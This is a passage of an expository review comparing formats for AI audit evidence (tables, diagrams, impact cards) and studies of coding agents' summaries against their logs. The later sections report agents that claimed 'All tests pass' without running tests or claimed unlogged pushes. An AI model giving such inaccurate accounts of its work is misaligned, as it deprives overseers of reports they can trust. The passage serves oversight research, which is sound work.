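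The table's headings named each type of element, while readers of the diagram had to know what the icons meant. To test how much this mattered, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, added a third format, a diagram structured like the CORAS one but with written labels instead of icons. They showed one format to each of 61 professionals, who averaged over nine years of work experience.

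| Readers | Format | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 students | Table | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| | Diagram with icons | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 83 students | Table | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| | Diagram with icons | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 61 professionals | Table | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| | Diagram with labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | Diagram with icons | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The table did best in all three studies, and its advantage was larger for recall than for precision. For every five correct items, students with the diagram missed about one more than students with the table. An auditor who makes the same kind of mistake could find four ways for patient data to leak, check the controls on those four and approve the system without noticing a fifth.

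This result surprised the researchers because the questions were about relationships between elements, and cognitive fit theory seemed to predict that the diagram would work better. Labunets and colleagues suggest that a row in a table also represents a relationship. To find the worst harm a cyber criminal could do to confidential data, a reader of the table looks up each row that mentions a cyber criminal and reads across. A reader of the diagram follows one path to its end, then has to go back to each fork and follow the other branches. The table repeats "Cyber criminal" in several rows, but the repetition seems to hinder readers less than the branching does. Since a table is also diagrammatic in Larkin and Simon's sense, these studies compare two spatial arrangements and don't show that prose is better than a diagram.

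The evidence about labels is weaker. Professionals did better on average with the labelled diagram than with the icons, but the difference in recall was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also discarded five of the 12 questions because the versions for diagram readers used terms from the table. Those readers had already struggled with the faulty questions, which may have left them with less time or confidence for the others. The student studies didn't have this problem, so the table's advantage over the icons doesn't depend on the flawed study.

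*Analysing the use of graphs to represent the results of Systematic Reviews* (2021) tested how well 24 people understood the results of research reviews shown as graphs, tables or both. Average scores were 93.3 percent with graphs, 89.4 percent with tables and 86.5 percent with both. Readers took about 9 minutes with graphs and about 32 with tables. Each format had only eight readers, so the differences in score could easily be chance, though the difference in time is large. Graphs of research results may also have little in common with a network of threats and controls.

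#### From finding facts to finding faults

All of these experiments asked people what a document contained. Someone could answer every question about the clinic's audit correctly without considering whether the test included Spanish. The results therefore apply to the first part of an auditor's job, finding every claim, risk and control relevant to a question, but not directly to the judgement that follows.

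A few older experiments that Labunets and colleagues summarise come closer to that judgement. Hoisl and colleagues compared three notations for software tests in 2014, with tasks that included detecting errors in the software models. People were faster and more accurate with structured natural language than with a diagram or a more formal text. Stålhane and Sindre asked people to identify hazards that a design might cause. People found more hazards involving users' behaviour with written descriptions, and more in the system's internal workings with sequence diagrams, which show the messages between its parts. A similar split could occur with AI audits. A diagram of how data moves through the clinic's assistant might expose a missing safeguard, while a written account of a patient's visit might prompt someone to ask about Spanish.

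Managers and members of the public also read audit summaries. Ottensooser and colleagues found in 2012 that everyone they tested understood written descriptions of business processes well, but only students who knew the diagram notation understood the diagrams well. This favours prose or a simple table over GSN for a summary that anyone may need to read.

### Cards and full reports

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared a conventional impact assessment report for an AI system with a card they designed. The card summarises the system's purpose, data, benefits and risks. Each group of risks appears with the measures against it, and a grid shows who is affected. The report covered the same content in more detail.

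The participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each person read about two invented systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates, using the card for one and the report for the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card.

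The experiment can't show whether the layout or the shorter text made the difference, because the card changed both. The scoring also limits what the result means for audits. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which document each participant had read, rated the emails on a five-point scale, giving high marks for a clear recommendation backed by specific arguments about risks, benefits and safeguards. Neither document contained a planted error, so an email could earn full marks by accurately repeating the document's claims, and a summary that helps readers do that could also help them repeat false claims.

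Colour is another reason to measure errors. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which colour, particularly red, made people perceive more risk. Their card includes a coloured bar for the system's legal risk level, ranging from blue for minimal to red for unacceptable. The bar could change a reader's criterion without improving sensitivity, as the red warnings did in the restaurant experiment. An auditor's rating shown in green could instead make readers less inclined to look for faults.

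In *RiskRAG* (2025), participants compared a structured report on an AI model's risks with a plainer text, and their comments on the more visual format were mixed. One said that a heat map of the risks "made it easier to spot key risks quickly". Another said that understanding it "was a bit of a struggle" at first, and some found the plainer text easier to interpret. These comments describe participants' preferences and don't measure how accurately they understood either format.

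### What agents leave out of their own reports

People reviewing an agent often start with the final summary it wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these summaries with the logs of 5,115 coding sessions. On average, a summary referred to 9.4 percent of the actions in the log.

That figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with the median four claims could cover at most 4 of the 59 actions in a median session, or about 7 percent. No readable summary would score much higher. The more useful finding is that omissions are a weak sign of problems with the code. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions.

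The researchers also asked a language model to reconstruct the types of action in each log from the report alone, and told it not to add actions that the report didn't imply. Its average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer who knows how such work usually goes might guess more of the log, but a guess about what an agent probably did is poor evidence for an audit.

About a third of the claims described an outcome instead of an action. These claims are often the ones a reviewer most needs to check. In one case the agent reported, "All tests pass", but it had never run the tests, and the log contained only commands that read and searched files, including the test files. In another, it reported that it had sent its changes to a shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such step, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt either report.

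Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. Their measure exaggerates this pattern. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence of steps the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The pattern still matters because a reviewer who has only the plan and the report may take a match between the two as confirmation that the agent did the work.

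### Linking claims to evidence

One remedy is to connect each claim in a report to the part of the log that supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built LEDGER, a tool that does this for coding agents. LEDGER keeps a copy of the session's records and uses a language model to group them into single pieces of work, such as a command and its result. The model then groups these into phases, such as inspecting the data or checking the output. It also adds labelled arrows, which may show that a command produced a file, that a test checked a change or that a result supports a claim. The reviewer can start at the final claim, follow the arrows backwards and open the original record.

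The researchers demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions. In the first, an agent analysed hourly air pollution measurements. Its program failed because a software component was missing, and the graph linked this failure to the repair, the successful second run and the finished chart. In the second, an agent added a function to a software library and tested it, then noticed that the function mishandled missing data, fixed it and ran another test. The agent's final message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which test had covered which behaviour. An auditor would need the same kind of detail to discover that the clinic's test had covered only English.

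These examples show what a reviewer could find with LEDGER, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether other people would find the same things, or find them faster than with an ordinary log. They also warn that the model's groups and arrows can be incomplete or wrong, so the tool keeps the original records available.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich provide some evidence on how often a model might draw a false arrow. They used a small model to decide whether actions in the log supported claims that simple text matching couldn't place, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they judged unsupported. LEDGER's model may be more reliable. But a tool that made similar errors would connect many unsupported claims to evidence, and reviewers who trusted the arrows would be worse off than if they had seen no connection.

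#### Less trust, but no change in behaviour

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a tool of this kind on people. PaperTrail is a chatbot that answers questions about scientific papers. It splits each answer into separate claims and matches them to claims and evidence in the papers. Red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, so the reader can see omissions as well as unsupported statements. In the clinic's case, a red card might show that the test used only English messages.

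Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They had PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a chatbot that linked its sentences to passages in the papers, as many commercial products do.

| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
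| Similarity of final text to draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the drops in trust and usability were statistically significant. People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail but kept about as much of its draft.

Several features of the experiment made a change in behaviour less likely. Participants had a target of about 20 minutes per draft, and new questions took around 90 seconds to answer. Some complained of clutter, with panels so small that they could read only a line or two at a time. PaperTrail also analysed the chatbot's answers rather than the draft, so to correct the draft, participants had to notice a problem in an answer, remember it and find the corresponding sentence in another panel. These are typical conditions for the split-attention effect, although participants reported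 almost the same workload with both tools.

The lower trust might have been justified, or PaperTrail might have made people suspicious of good answers as well as bad ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't measure whether the final texts were accurate, so the experiment doesn't show which is true. The similarity score doesn't help either, because it counts how many words people changed. Someone who corrected the one false figure in a draft would seem to have relied on the model almost completely.
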